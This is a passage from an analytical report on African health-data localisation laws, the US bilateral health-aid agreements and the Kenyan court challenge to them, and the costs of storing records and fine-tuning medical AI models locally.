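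Kenyan hospitals must obey two laws. The older is the *Data Protection Act* of 2019, as published by Kenya Law. It lets an organisation send ordinary personal data abroad if it proves to the Data Commissioner, the national regulator, that it has appropriate safeguards, or if the transfer is necessary for a listed reason such as the public interest. Section 49 is stricter for sensitive data, including health records. It requires the patient's consent and confirmation of safeguards before anyone processes the data outside Kenya, and the commissioner can still suspend or prohibit the transfer.

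The same Act lets a minister require some processing to be done on servers in Kenya. The government used this power in the *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022). According to the law firm CMS, anyone who processes data for the "strategic interests of the state" must use a data centre in Kenya or keep at least one working copy of the data there. These interests include primary and secondary health care, so the rule applies to most hospitals.

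An earlier draft would have required the processing itself to take place in Kenya. In *Data Localization in the Cloud Computing Era*, Immaculate Kassait writes that her office, which enforces the Act, settled for requiring a local copy after hearing from affected organisations. Some had asked how Kenya could insist on localisation when cloud services weren't available there.

If Ghana's health service had kept a working copy of DHIMS2 in Accra, the outage after Akamai suspended its servers might have lasted hours instead of nine days. But the rule requiring a local copy still lets the hospital use its other copy in Ireland, so it does little to control what anyone learns from the data.

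The *Digital Health Act* (2023), also published by Kenya Law, goes much further. It makes a new Digital Health Agency the custodian of all health data in Kenya. Section 47 restricts transfers abroad to health tourism. But section 46 sets conditions for people who send biological samples, tissue or images abroad for health research. They must notify the health minister before sharing the health information, follow the minister's guidance on storing and destroying it, and report their findings. Parliament is unlikely to have set conditions for transfers that it meant to ban in the next section. The published list of things that researchers may send includes "heal the images", presumably a misprint for "health images", which would cover X-rays.

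A hospital's lawyer could make two arguments that section 47 does not apply. Renting a server may not count as sharing records, since the cloud company only runs the machine. And X-rays that nobody can trace to a patient may not count as personal health information, which the Act defines as only data about an identified or identifiable person. Violating the section can bring a fine of up to one million shillings (about US$7,700), two years in prison or both, so a cautious hospital would ask the ministry before relying on either argument.

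The Data Protection Act also exempts data that an organisation processes only for research, if it publishes nothing that identifies a patient. A company training a model for sale probably wouldn't qualify, and the exemption doesn't extend to the Digital Health Act.

Kenya is gathering patient data under state control. The Kenya Gazette's *The Digital Health (Data Exchange Component) Regulations* (2025) gave organisations with digital health records six months to join a national exchange. National and county data banks will collect a minimum set of data on each patient. These rules and the export limits give the ministry more power over health data, but do not necessarily give patients more.

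### Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana

Rwanda comes closest to a general requirement to store data at home. Under Article 50 of its 2021 data protection law, organisations must store personal data in Rwanda unless the National Cyber Security Authority has given them a certificate to store it elsewhere. A transfer abroad also needs the authority's approval, the patient's consent or another ground listed in the law. A hospital in Kigali could therefore use the Irish GPUs only after getting a certificate. Rwanda's health ministry would also need one for any patient records it keeps on Amazon's servers abroad.

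Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 lets a hospital transfer records abroad if a law, a contract or an approved set of company rules binds the recipient to protect them adequately. The hospital may also transfer them if the patient consents after hearing about the risks. But Nigeria's information technology agency, in guidelines first issued in 2013, tells ministries to host government data inside the country. A private hospital in Lagos could probably train its model in Ireland, while a federal teaching hospital would first have to find out whether its patients' records count as government data.

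South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act takes a similar approach to Nigeria's. A hospital may send health data abroad if the recipient is bound by a law or agreement that gives adequate protection, if the patient consents, or if one of a few other exceptions applies. The hospital needs prior authorisation from the Information Regulator to send health records to a country without adequate protection. *Governance-by-Design as an Enabler of AI in Digital Health* (Townsend, 2025) describes the Act's transfer conditions as "enabling".

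In 2021, a draft of South Africa's National Policy on Data and Cloud proposed that all data generated in the country should be the country's property. The final policy of May 2024 dropped this proposal, but still requires government data that bear on national security and sovereignty to stay in the country. It leaves other transfers to the existing Act. One hospital's X-ray archive is unlikely to qualify as national security data, though a ministry could argue that a health database covering the whole population does.

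Under Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012, a hospital must name the countries to which it may send data when it registers with the Data Protection Commission. The hospital also has general duties to protect the records and use them lawfully, wherever they are. In late 2025 the government published a draft bill to replace the Act.

CIPESA's *Towards Regulation of App Based Health Data in Africa* (2026), a brief by a digital rights group based in Kampala, lists South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria among countries moving to require national or regional storage of sensitive health data. The brief relies on a company's guide for this claim. The claim overstates South Africa's position, because neither the country's data protection law nor the 2024 policy contains such a rule for health data in general.

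### Fines and court orders

Regulators have punished companies for moving data abroad, but the clearest examples come from outside health care. In 2017 Rwanda's utilities regulator fined the phone company MTN about US$8.5 million for running its computer systems from Uganda in breach of its licence. In July 2025 Nigeria's Data Protection Commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira (about US$500,000) for violations that included illegal transfers abroad.

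Kenya's data commissioner has handled more than 9,000 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders, according to Clyde & Co's *Health Data Protection in Kenya* (2026). The law firm doesn't say how many involved data transfers. The largest fine the commissioner can impose in one penalty notice is five million shillings (about US$38,000) or 1% of a company's yearly turnover, whichever is lower. That is a small sum for a large cloud company, so the commissioner's power to suspend a transfer is probably the greater threat.

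The Kenyan regulator has also proposed guidance that would extend the local-copy rule to transport apps (Techweez, 2026). The most forceful intervention on health data came in December 2025, when a court suspended the data-sharing part of Kenya's health agreement with the United States.

### The analysis of 37 laws

Researchers who want data from several countries have to satisfy several data protection laws. Munung, Staunton and colleagues (2024), in *Data protection legislation in Africa and pathways for enhancing compliance*, set out to compare 37 of them, from 34 countries and three regional bodies. They found the full text of 36 and analysed the 31 in English or French. The collection also included a bill and three cybersecurity laws. It is already somewhat out of date, since CIPESA counts at least 44 African countries with data protection laws.

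Munung and colleagues found that these laws class health and genetic data as sensitive and so subject them to stricter conditions. In Guinea, Niger and Senegal, researchers need the data protection authority's approval to use such data, even if the data never leave the country. A Senegalese application must include the research protocol, the origin of the data and reports from the scientific and ethics committees. In Tunisia, a researcher who wants to reuse old records needs consent from the patients or, if they can't be reached, from their heirs or guardians.

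The study lists the main legal grounds for transferring data abroad in 19 countries. Eighteen allow a transfer if the destination protects the data adequately. In 11 of these, the regulator decides what is adequate. In the other seven, including Kenya and South Africa, the organisation holding the data decides. A hospital that makes this decision itself can transfer data sooner, but it is responsible if it gets the decision wrong.

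Consent is a ground for transfer in 12 of the 19 countries studied. The study's text lists only four countries where it isn't, but its table is blank for seven, so researchers should check the law itself. Where consent is a ground, it generally has to be specific to the transfer and name the destination, so a patient's agreement to "medical research" would not be enough to send their data to GPUs in Ireland.

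A team that wants to combine X-rays from Kenya, Mali and Togo on one foreign server can't rely on patient consent alone. Kenya requires safeguards as well as each patient's consent. According to the study's table, consent is not a ground for transfer in Mali or Togo. Mali accepts standard contract clauses, while Togo requires protection that its regulator judges adequate.

Munung and colleagues also state that every country with a data protection law forbids transfers except on listed grounds. Ghana is a counterexample, and their table of grounds omits both Ghana and Rwanda. They argue more persuasively that scientists who are unsure of the law and afraid of penalties may hesitate to share data even when they could do so legally.

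### The African Union's instruments

The African Union tried to bring these laws closer together in 2014 by adopting the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. Countries that ratify it agree to forbid transfers of personal data to states outside the Union that lack adequate protection, unless the national regulator authorises the transfer. They must also require authorisation for processing that involves genetic information or health research. The convention took effect only in June 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. The fifteen countries included Ghana and Rwanda but not Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. Ratification alone changes little for a hospital. Ghana, for example, ratified in 2019 without adding a transfer rule to its own Act.

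The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework is non-binding. It warns against strict data localisation, but *Strengthening health data governance in Africa*, a call to action by the campaign coalition Transform Health, points out that the framework also treats health data as a special category that needs more rigorous protection. Supporters and opponents of localisation can therefore both cite the framework.

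The African Continental Health Data Governance Framework is meant to fill in the details for health. Africa CDC announced it in Cairo in 2025 and planned to have the AU summit endorse it in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Africa Sets Course to Strengthen and Harmonise Health Data Governance*. CIPESA writes that it was endorsed that month, but Africa CDC (2026) called it "forthcoming" in a statement after the summit. Member states validated the text only in October. Africa CDC still has to add the amendments they agreed and expects the AU to consider the result in 2027.

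The framework builds on the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and the AU's digital strategy for 2020 to 2030. It would guide countries in writing their own laws, so it would not override Kenya's section 47 or Rwanda's Article 50. Under its federated approach, countries would share data but keep their own systems. Africa CDC already describes its Central Data Repository, a disease surveillance project financed by the Global Fund, in similar terms, as allAfrica's *Africa CDC Establishes Central Data Repository to Strengthen Public Health Surveillance* reports. (Federated learning is something else, a way of training one model without moving the records.)

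Africa CDC's framework could work well for outbreaks, where countries mostly need to exchange case counts and laboratory findings. Training an X-ray model takes thousands of individual images, and it is unclear from Africa CDC's announcement whether a hospital in Kigali could train on images from Nairobi. Ayub Manya, a digital health official in Kenya's health ministry, said in allAfrica that the framework would let countries share data securely "while retaining control over it". To share patient records on those terms, Kenya would have to amend section 47 or clarify what it means.

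Regional bodies are also writing their own rules. Central African states validated a general data governance framework in Brazzaville in the same week of October, according to UNECA's *ECCAS validates regional data governance framework to advance digital integration* (2026).

### Is strict localisation worth having?

The best argument against strict localisation is that most African countries have too little data to work alone, as the Uganda-only study of kidney function showed. If Uganda, Malawi and Nigeria each kept genetic records within its borders, researchers would have to analyse them separately and combine only the results. This is possible but takes more work and more staff at each site.

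In *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data*, Edward, Goudou Coffie and colleagues (2026) complain more broadly about conflicting national rules. They note that Africa has more than 25% of the world's disease burden but less than 4% of its clinical trials. Data laws can explain only part of this gap, since trials also depend on money, hospitals and drug regulators. Localisation causes the most difficulty where a country has few processors of its own. Naziri (2026) makes this point about AI in particular, but also warns that data sent abroad may escape national oversight.

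Patients may want fewer restrictions than their governments do. In public meetings held by Munung and colleagues, people tended to favour minimal limits on data sharing if their communities benefited and researchers told them how their data were used. The team gives no numbers, so this is weak evidence.

Strict rules may also conflict with continental trade law. In February 2024 the AU adopted a digital trade protocol to the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement meant to create a single African market. Countries that join the protocol agree to allow data transfers for digital trade and not to make each other's businesses use local computing facilities. They can make exceptions for legitimate public goals, and a health ministry would cite patients' privacy. The protocol also protects businesses based in other member countries, so a Kenyan rule that shut out a South African data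 centre would be easier to challenge than one that shut out a data centre in Virginia. The protocol binds a country only once it is in force and the country has ratified it.

CIPESA proposes "trusted zones" in which African countries recognise one another's safeguards and let health data move between them. In such a zone, a Rwandan hospital could train its model on GPUs in Cape Town instead of waiting for GPUs in Kigali, as it would have to under a rule that kept health data in the country. The zones might also satisfy officials who want to keep data on the continent. Landry Dongmo Tsague, a director at Africa CDC, said in *Africa-led AI crucial for self-reliant healthcare* (2025) that the long-term goal is for African data to "stay in Africa".

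Supporters of localisation can reply that a country without such rules has nothing to bargain with. If a company may already copy Ghanaian X-rays to Ireland, it has little reason to offer Ghana cheaper software or a share of the profits. This is a good argument for some restriction, but it favours permits over bans, because a regulator can attach conditions to a permit. Rwanda's storage certificates could work this way if the law let the cybersecurity authority consider benefits as well as security. Under a literal reading of section 47, a Kenyan minister could not offer a permit at all.

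Storage rules also leave a large gap because they cover records but not the models trained on them. A foreign company could rent a server in Nairobi, train a model on Kenyan X-rays without sending any images abroad, and take the model out of the country. Neither of Kenya's two Acts sets terms for this, so to get anything in return, the ministry would have to write them into its agreement with the company.

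How much a country can ask for depends on how easily the company could go elsewhere. An ultrasound developer that needs images from half a dozen women can go to another country if the first asks too much. In genetics, data from one African population often can't stand in for another's, so Uganda has much more bargaining power. Neighbouring countries would also gain bargaining power by agreeing on common terms, and for that purpose such an agreement may be the most useful thing the continental framework could bring about.

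## Health data as a condition of aid and a source of income

In October 2023 the drug company GSK paid $20 million for a year's access to DNA data from the American testing company 23andMe. Two years later the United States offered Kenya $1.6 billion in health aid over five years, in a deal that also gave the United States access to some Kenyan health data. Both deals bear on the fifth premise, that control over data brings value through better tools, research and income. They suggest that records alone earn fairly little, and that a country gains more by setting terms before anyone else has a copy of its data.

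### The value argument

Francisca Mutapi argued in Semafor in May 2026 that African countries risk supplying health data while others profit from it, unless they store and process the data themselves. She writes that Africa has some of the world's most diverse and least represented health data, but that much of the infrastructure for analysing it is elsewhere. By some estimates, data centres outside the continent handle 70% to 90% of African cloud traffic. Whoever stores and processes data is often best placed to build the models, set the standards and take the profit.

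Health data can bring income to Africa only if companies want the data, the organisation that holds it can build a model, the model makes money, and the holder can keep that money in Africa.

Building a model takes engineers, computing power and permission to use the records, as well as the data itself. Akamai stored Ghana's disease reports for a fee, which gave it the power to cut off access to them but no obvious right to train a model on them. The Senegalese institute IRESSEF had plenty of data and storage but too little computing power to use them. Mutapi's plan accounts for these needs by including research institutions, trained staff and regulators. A government that acted only on her warning about storage could buy a data centre and still have nobody able to train a model.

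Useful models don't always make money. MedSAM2, which did well on African brain tumours, is free to download. Much of the value of a good diagnostic tool goes to the patients it helps, and a country gets that value if its clinics can use the tool, whoever built it.

### What records sell for

23andMe had about 14 million customers, so GSK paid roughly $1.40 per customer. GSK bought DNA results in a standard format, many linked to customers' answers about their health. Patient records on paper cards would have no market value until someone had typed, matched and labelled them.

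Buyers pay much more for patient records that have been well prepared for research. In 2018 the drug company Roche paid $1.9 billion for the shares it didn't already own in Flatiron Health, an American company with the records of about two million cancer patients. That comes to more than $900 a patient, although Roche also got a software business and the staff who turned doctors' notes into research data.

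Genetic data from Africans might be worth more per person than 23andMe's data, because most of 23andMe's customers have European ancestry and developers of genetic risk scores lack African data. African chest X-rays would probably sell for less, because developers can get chest X-rays in many countries.

### Ebola samples, a British gene chip and 54gene

During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, foreign teams ran many of the testing laboratories. They sent thousands of blood samples to Europe and the United States, often without the patients' consent to research on them, and African scientists later struggled to find out who held the samples.

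One virus sample from Guinea went to a German institute, which asked commercial users to share any benefits. The American company Regeneron instead took the virus's genetic sequence from a public database and used it to develop an antibody treatment, according to Edward Hammond, who investigated the case for the campaign group Third World Network. The institute's condition therefore didn't apply. The American government later agreed to pay about $345 million for doses for its stockpile. Storing the sample in Conakry wouldn't have kept the sequence in Guinea once scientists had published it. Keeping the sequence secret would also have hindered researchers elsewhere, who needed it to track the epidemic.

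In 2019 whistleblowers accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, of planning to commercialise a gene chip (a tool for reading many DNA variants at once) designed with DNA from African volunteers. Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded its samples back. The institute said that it had made no money from the chip and that investigations had found no wrongdoing. The dispute was about what the volunteers and the African universities had agreed to, so clearer terms at the start would probably have prevented it.

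54gene, a Nigerian company founded in 2019, was meant to keep the value of African DNA in Africa. It planned to build a large collection of African DNA and health data and to work with drug companies. It raised about $45 million from investors and earned money from Covid-19 tests. When demand for the tests fell, it laid off staff, and it closed in 2023 after having three chief executives in about a year.

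54gene was a domestic company with the kind of data that drug companies are short of, but it couldn't earn enough from them to survive. Many of its investors were foreign, so some of the profit would have left Nigeria even if it had succeeded. One failure proves little, though, since most start-ups fail, and a publicly funded collection might have lasted.

### What the American health agreements cover

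By October 2026, 36 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, 25 of them in Africa, according to *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*, a list kept by the American consumer group Public Citizen. The agreements replace aid that went through USAID, the development agency the Trump administration closed in 2025. American money now goes mainly to governments and shrinks over time, while the governments promise to spend more of their own.

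Human Rights Watch (2026) compared seven of the African agreements. Six commit the country to negotiate a data-sharing arrangement but leave most of the details for later. All seven let American officials audit a sample of clinics and laboratories, usually up to 5% of them, and see the data they need for the audit. The other terms vary a good deal.

| Country | American money over five years | Data and specimens |
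|---|---|---|
| Kenya (void since December 2026) | $1.6 billion | Aggregate data for seven years; no specimen agreement |
| Nigeria | $2.08 billion | Specimens within five days of an American request, with approval from a committee |
| Uganda | $1.7 billion | Specimens; data sharing must follow Ugandan law; unannounced checks at clinics |
| Rwanda | Part of a $228 million package | Specimens; a 25-year term |
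| Zambia | $1.52 billion | Data for monitoring the funded programmes; no specimens or individual records |

The amounts for Kenya and Uganda come from Cullinan's *Kenya's High Court Suspends US Health Deal* (2025). Those for Nigeria, Rwanda and Zambia come from allAfrica's *Kenyan Court Voids $2.45 Billion U.S. Health Deal* (2026), *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power* (2026) and Zimba's *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (2026).

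Specimens are samples of viruses and other pathogens, sometimes in a patient's blood or tissue. They often come with genetic sequences and details such as the patient's age, sex and location. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) examines seven specimen agreements. The standard text lets the American government pass specimens to up to ten outside organisations, including drug companies. If a company develops a vaccine "primarily" from one country's specimens, the United States will prioritise that country's requests, but only after meeting American needs. Vaccines often combine material from several samples, so the United States could argue that no single country was the main source.

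Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda negotiated a right to know who receives their specimens, but their versions also drop the limit of ten organisations. Nigeria and Uganda will get credit in publications. These gains are small, but they show that the standard text was negotiable.

### Kenya's data clause

Kenya refused to sign a specimen agreement, though Ouma Oluga, a senior health official, told Jerving (2025) that the Americans "really wanted" one. It did sign a detailed data agreement. Kenya promised "aggregate-level data from aggregate systems, dashboards, and reporting tools" for seven years, and the United States promised $175 million for data systems, according to The Standard's *Kenya to share only aggregate health data with U.S. under Sh323bn deal*. The two governments were to list the systems, users and reports that the agreement covered.

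Kenya also agreed not to provide individual-level or identifiable data "to the maximum extent practical", a phrase quoted in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*. Kenyans.co.ke's *List of Conditions U.S. Must Meet in New Health Deal with Kenya* paraphrases this as a ban unless such data are absolutely necessary, but "practical" is a much looser test. For example, an official who was short of time could argue that removing names from a file wasn't practical.

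Kenyan law would have limited that excuse. Legal scholar Shirley Genga points out in JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* that under the data agreement, Kenyan law prevails wherever it conflicts with American law, and Kenya's statutes restrict exports of personal health data. Human Rights Watch found that Kenyan law prevails only for audits, but it was assessing the main agreement rather than the data agreement attached to it.

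The audits may be a greater risk to patients than the dashboards. All seven agreements that Human Rights Watch studied give American officials access to data to check that American money doesn't pay for abortions. Liberia, Mozambique and Rwanda promised "any data" for this purpose without explicit privacy safeguards. An auditor who opens a clinic's files could read about individual women, which isn't possible from national totals.

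### "25 years" of data, and American AI

Human Rights Watch found terms of five to ten years in the agreements it read, except for Rwanda's, which runs for 25. African Business' *US aid-for-data deals meet African resistance* is wrong to describe the agreements in general as five years of funding in return for up to 25 years of patient data and pathogens. The 25-year figure probably spread from early versions of the specimen agreement. Cullinan reported in December 2025 that the specimen agreements had started at 25 years, but that those Health Policy Watch had seen ran for seven to ten.

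Munga and Mosero (2026) report in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test* that Zambia's negotiators questioned giving data for up to 25 years in return for five years of aid. The 25-year figure is wrong for Kenya, but the complaint is still fair there because Kenya would have supplied data for two years after the American money ended.

African Business also says that the Trump administration wants data that American technology companies can use to train AI, but it doesn't quote a clause that shows this. Genga mainly criticises the Kenyan data agreement for making no provision for AI. Munga and Mosero say that Kenya's deal neither authorises nor forbids using pathogen data for purposes beyond health cooperation. According to People Daily, the data agreement provides data "for purposes of implementation of the Cooperation Framework". Kenya could have cited that wording against a company that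 trained a commercial model on the data, though it might have struggled to find out about the training.

Monthly totals would be of little use to an AI company because they can't be used to train a diagnostic model. Specimens and their genetic sequences are more valuable, and the specimen agreements explicitly allow American companies to develop tests and treatments from them. Aggrey Aluso, who directs the Resilience Action Network Africa, called specimen sharing "the most contentious part of the agreements" in *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power*. The texts of the agreements support his complaint much better than the one about AI.

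Critics also warn that AI could identify people in anonymised data. Munga and Mosero cite studies in which researchers did this, but those studies used individual hospital and insurance records, which carry a higher risk of identification than aggregate totals. Totals can still reveal someone's identity when the numbers are small. If a dashboard showed one new HIV case among teenage girls at a village clinic in March, neighbours might guess who she was.

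### The Kenyan court case

The dispute began two days before the signing, when the whistleblower Nelson Amenya posted what appeared to be a model agreement online. Amenya warned that it would give the United States complete access to Kenya's national health database, under American law. The signed terms were stricter, but the Consumer Federation of Kenya and Senator Okiya Omtatah challenged them in court. The federation argued that once the data were abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall them or oversee their use, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). The High Court suspended data sharing on 11 December 2025 and the whole deal on 19 December.

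The government asked the Court of Appeal to lift the suspension, warning that it threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans. The court lifted it on 12 May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. The judges wrote that people who depended on treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria might die, "which is an irreversible consequence", according to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026). Both sides argued that they were preventing permanent harm. The court put the patients' lives first but did not decide whether the deal was legal.

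On 8 December 2026 Judge Patricia Nyaundi of the High Court declared the health agreement and the data agreement void. She found that the government had ignored the constitution's requirements for public participation, transparency and accountability, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Kenya's High Court Rules US Health MOU Is 'Unconstitutional'*. She also refused the government's request to suspend her ruling for 30 days.

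Nyaundi called health data a national strategic asset that Kenya could not share with another country without constitutional safeguards and public oversight. She noted that the agreement allowed personal information to be shared in some circumstances. The health minister, Aden Duale, said the government would appeal and obey the ruling in the meantime, according to allAfrica's *Govt to Appeal Ruling Declaring $2.5 Billion U.S. Health Deal Unconstitutional* (2026).

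The ruling rests mainly on how the government made the deal. If ministers consulted the public properly and then signed a similar text, the main objection would disappear, although opponents could still cite the judge's remarks about safeguards. The court stopped the transfer by applying the constitution, a form of control that does not depend on where Kenya keeps its servers.

### Why some countries refused and others signed

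Zimbabwe withdrew from its talks. Nick Mangwana, a senior information ministry official, said the country would have supplied biological resources and data for a long period with no guarantee of access to any resulting vaccines, tests or treatments. He added that the United States was not offering its own disease data in return. Ghana has not signed either, and African Business cites concerns about data privacy and sovereignty without giving further detail.

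Zambia refused the first terms of a US health agreement and then signed better ones. The talks stalled over data privacy and an American attempt to tie the money to critical minerals, according to Polity's *Zambia to sign $1.5bn US health pact after resolving differences over data-sharing* (2026). Human Rights Watch describes a leaked draft that made the health agreement depend on a second, unpublished agreement. The New York Times reported that this second agreement would require Zambia to change how it governs its minerals. A leaked American memo discussed withdrawing aid "on a massive scale" to pressure the government.

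The agreement Zambia signed on 8 October 2026 no longer contained the specimen and patient-data clauses. According to Al Mouahidi's *Zambia secures $1.5bn US health funding after revising data-sharing terms* (2026), data sharing now covers only what officials need to monitor the funded programmes. The health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that even the original draft had contained no minerals clause. This is misleading, though it may be literally true because the leaked clause referred to another document. The United States is still seeking a minerals deal, according to Cullinan's *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement* (2026).

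Zambia's experience is the best evidence that refusing can work. It got $1.52 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion package the New York Times described in March, though the two figures may not cover the same things. But Zambia is Africa's second-largest copper producer, so the United States had another reason to keep negotiating. Zimbabwe's position looks worse. The campaign group Health GAP warned in the title of a September 2026 report that the country's health services could collapse.

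Most governments signed because they needed the money and had little time to replace it. Semafor reports that African leaders wanted more control over large health budgets, and that those in countries with weaker data laws could expect less resistance at home. According to Peter Waiswa of Makerere University, Uganda's parliament had not seen the agreement by January 2026. Such deals give the ministers who sign them some control over the budget, but may reduce patients' control over their own records.

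The United States also seems to be doing more than buying data. It offered Kenya $320 million a year. Even if Kenya had DNA data like 23andMe's on all of its roughly 55 million people, selling it at GSK's price per person would bring in only about $80 million a year, and Kenya was offering dashboards. The American government wants early warning of outbreaks and a way to check how countries spend its money, and it can ask for a great deal because patients need their medicines. A country that turned down the aid couldn't expect to replace it by selling the same data elsewhere.

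### Is "data colonialism" the right name?

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias popularised the term "data colonialism", which compares companies taking data from people's lives to colonisers taking land and labour. The Ebola samples fit this description well, because foreigners took them from sick people who had little chance to refuse, kept them abroad and left African scientists asking where they were. The pressure on Zambia over its copper is even closer to colonialism in the older sense.

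The comparison works less well for most health records, because a hospital that shares copies of its X-rays still has the originals, while a country that loses a mine can no longer dig there. The harm comes from lost privacy, lost bargaining power and unfair terms, and a contract or a court can prevent some of it. A hospital that withholds its X-rays may also hurt its own patients, because tools not adapted to its machines may misread their scans.

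The term can also hide what African governments do. Kenya's ministers negotiated the American deal in private, and Kenyans took them to court. Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath asks in African Business whether a government has the right to give its citizens' data away at all, a question that would also arise if Kenya sold the data to a company in Nairobi.

### Bargaining together

Alberto Lemma of ODI Global, a British think tank, wants African countries to bargain as a group. In African Business, he proposes a "mini-OPEC", modelled on the group of oil-exporting countries, that would trade access to their data for AI tools, medicines, lower prices and research partnerships. He argues that a country that withholds its data is no worse off than before, but this is untrue for a country that depends on American HIV drugs and could lose them by refusing.

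Oil is also much easier to withhold than data. If one oil exporter defies a cartel, it can sell only the oil it has, and the buyer soon needs more. But if one country shares an X-ray collection, every developer in the world can copy it. A data cartel would also start late, since 25 African countries have already signed separate agreements with the United States. A cartel might work for genetic data, which are harder to replace, or for a new virus in the first weeks of an outbreak, before the virus reaches countries outside the group.

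Indonesia once won better terms for sharing virus samples by withholding them. In 2006, when it was the country worst hit by H5N1 bird flu, it stopped sending samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because it had no assurance of access to the vaccines that companies might make from them. In 2011, after five years of negotiation, WHO members agreed on rules that linked the sharing of pandemic flu viruses to a supply of vaccines and other products. Indonesia's leverage depended on the virus being widely feared.

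African countries are seeking similar rules for other pathogens as part of WHO's 2025 pandemic agreement. Under their proposal, each country would keep its materials and raw sequence data or choose where to keep them, and users would have to accept terms before getting access to them. In a health emergency, manufacturers would set aside 20% of their vaccines and other products, half as donations and half at cost. WHO would distribute these according to need, whether or not a recipient country's samples had been used to make them. Negotiators had not settled the text when Public Citizen described it in July 2026, and European countries had put forward a rival plan.

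The American agreements could undermine these rules. The United States has left WHO, so a company that received a Rwandan specimen from the American government would owe nothing under the rules. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, replies that the United States wants at most 50 such agreements, while WHO has 194 members. That is only partly reassuring, because a dangerous outbreak could easily start in one of the 50. Public Citizen suggests that African countries agree to share specimens only through common databases, which the American agreements allow. This would cost little and would not require any country to cancel an agreement.

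Hospitals and ministries that share data for AI are safer taking benefits early than relying on promises of future profit. In 2003 South Africa's state research council agreed to share with the San people its income from hoodia, a plant they had long used to suppress hunger, but the companies developing it dropped the project and the San received very little. UK Biobank, a British research collection, benefited early when four drug companies put £100 million towards reading the genomes of its half a million volunteers. In return, the companies got nine months' exclusive use of the data before other researchers could apply.

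A Kenyan hospital could ask an X-ray developer to pay for labelling its images, give it a copy of the labelled images, and let public clinics use the finished model for free. The hospital would then still have the labelled images if the company failed. It could also tell patients how they would benefit from sharing their scans, which would be hard to do with a royalty that might never be paid.

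## What domestic storage and computing cost

Even at African prices, a hospital could store a million chest X-rays for roughly $10,000 a year and fine-tune a medical model on them for under $3,000, without needing a national data centre. The sixth premise, that the cost is bearable, is therefore true of the storage and computing that most medical AI requires. It is much more doubtful for the large data centres that ministers and their suppliers often have in mind, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need enough customers to use their capacity.

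### Storing a million X-rays

At ten megabytes each, a million chest X-rays fill ten terabytes. A careful hospital would keep three copies, at least one of them in another building, so it would need thirty terabytes.

At 2.5 cents per gigabyte a month, close to the big cloud providers' usual list price, a hospital would pay $750 a month, or $9,000 a year, to store three copies of 10 terabytes of data. If the provider also charged nine cents per gigabyte to move data out, the hospital would pay about $900 to take one full copy elsewhere.

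If the hospital instead buys three small storage servers for $5,000 each and replaces them every five years, it spends an average of $3,000 a year on them. Electricity and cooling might add $1,400, and a fifth of the time of an engineer who costs $30,000 a year adds $6,000, for a total of about $10,400 a year. The two options cost nearly the same, and the engineer accounts for more than half the cost of owning the servers. A hospital that already employs a good engineer can reasonably keep its own archive.

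### Running a live record system

The text in patients' records takes up little space. At 100 kilobytes a patient, the text for ten million people fills one terabyte. But a live system has to work day and night, so an engineer must always be on call. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five engineers, allowing for holidays, and five cost $150,000 a year at $30,000 each. The ministry also needs a second site that can take over if the first fails.

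Hosting is a small part of the cost of a record system. Most of the money goes on software, computers in clinics, networks and training. Lightwave received about $77 million for connecting some 450 Ghanaian facilities, or $171,000 each. Akamai's unpaid bill for Ghana's ten reporting servers was about $64,500. If that covered three months, a year's hosting would cost about $260,000, or 0.3% of what Lightwave received. The comparison is rough, because the reporting servers mostly hold totals and patient records need more capacity.

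A ministry that wants to own its servers can rent space for them in a commercial data centre, which is called colocation. The data-centre company supplies electricity, cooling and guards, and the ministry's staff run the machines. If a country has no suitable commercial centre, the government may have to build a small one.

### Fine-tuning a medical model

Running eight GPUs for a day uses 192 GPU-hours. Many medical tasks need less, and an ordinary gaming computer could fine-tune the fetal ultrasound model. In May 2026, an hour on an H100, an Nvidia GPU widely used for AI, cost about $13.55 in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide. The figures come from Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks GPU prices, in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). At those rates, the job would cost about $2,600 in Africa and $1,400 at the worldwide average. A law that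 required the X-rays to stay in the country would therefore add about $1,200, if GPUs were available to rent there.

Suppose the hospital buys its own server with eight H100s for $300,000 and spends another $60,000 on shipping, import charges, batteries and a generator. If all this lasts four years, it costs $90,000 a year. A specialist to run it might cost $40,000 a year and repairs $15,000, so the hospital would spend $145,000 a year even if it never used the server.

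The electricity is cheap by comparison. According to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, such a server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and a data centre in a hot climate typically uses 1.8 times as much electricity as its computers do, mainly because of cooling. A day's fine-tuning would use about 440 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $88 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. If staff switch the server off between jobs, the cost of an hour on one GPU depends mostly on how often the hospital uses the server.

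| Days a year the server is busy | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 12 | $63 |
| 58 | $13.50 |
| 110 | $7.30 |
| 330 | $2.75 |

A hospital that fine-tuned one model a month would pay about $12,200 each time on its own server, compared with $2,600 for renting in Africa. Owning becomes cheaper than renting in Africa at about 58 days of use a year, and cheaper than renting at the world average price at about 110 days. These figures depend on assumed prices, but idle time would still matter most if those prices were wrong. If the equipment cost half as much, the hospital would still pay about $44 per GPU-hour.

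### Training a large general model

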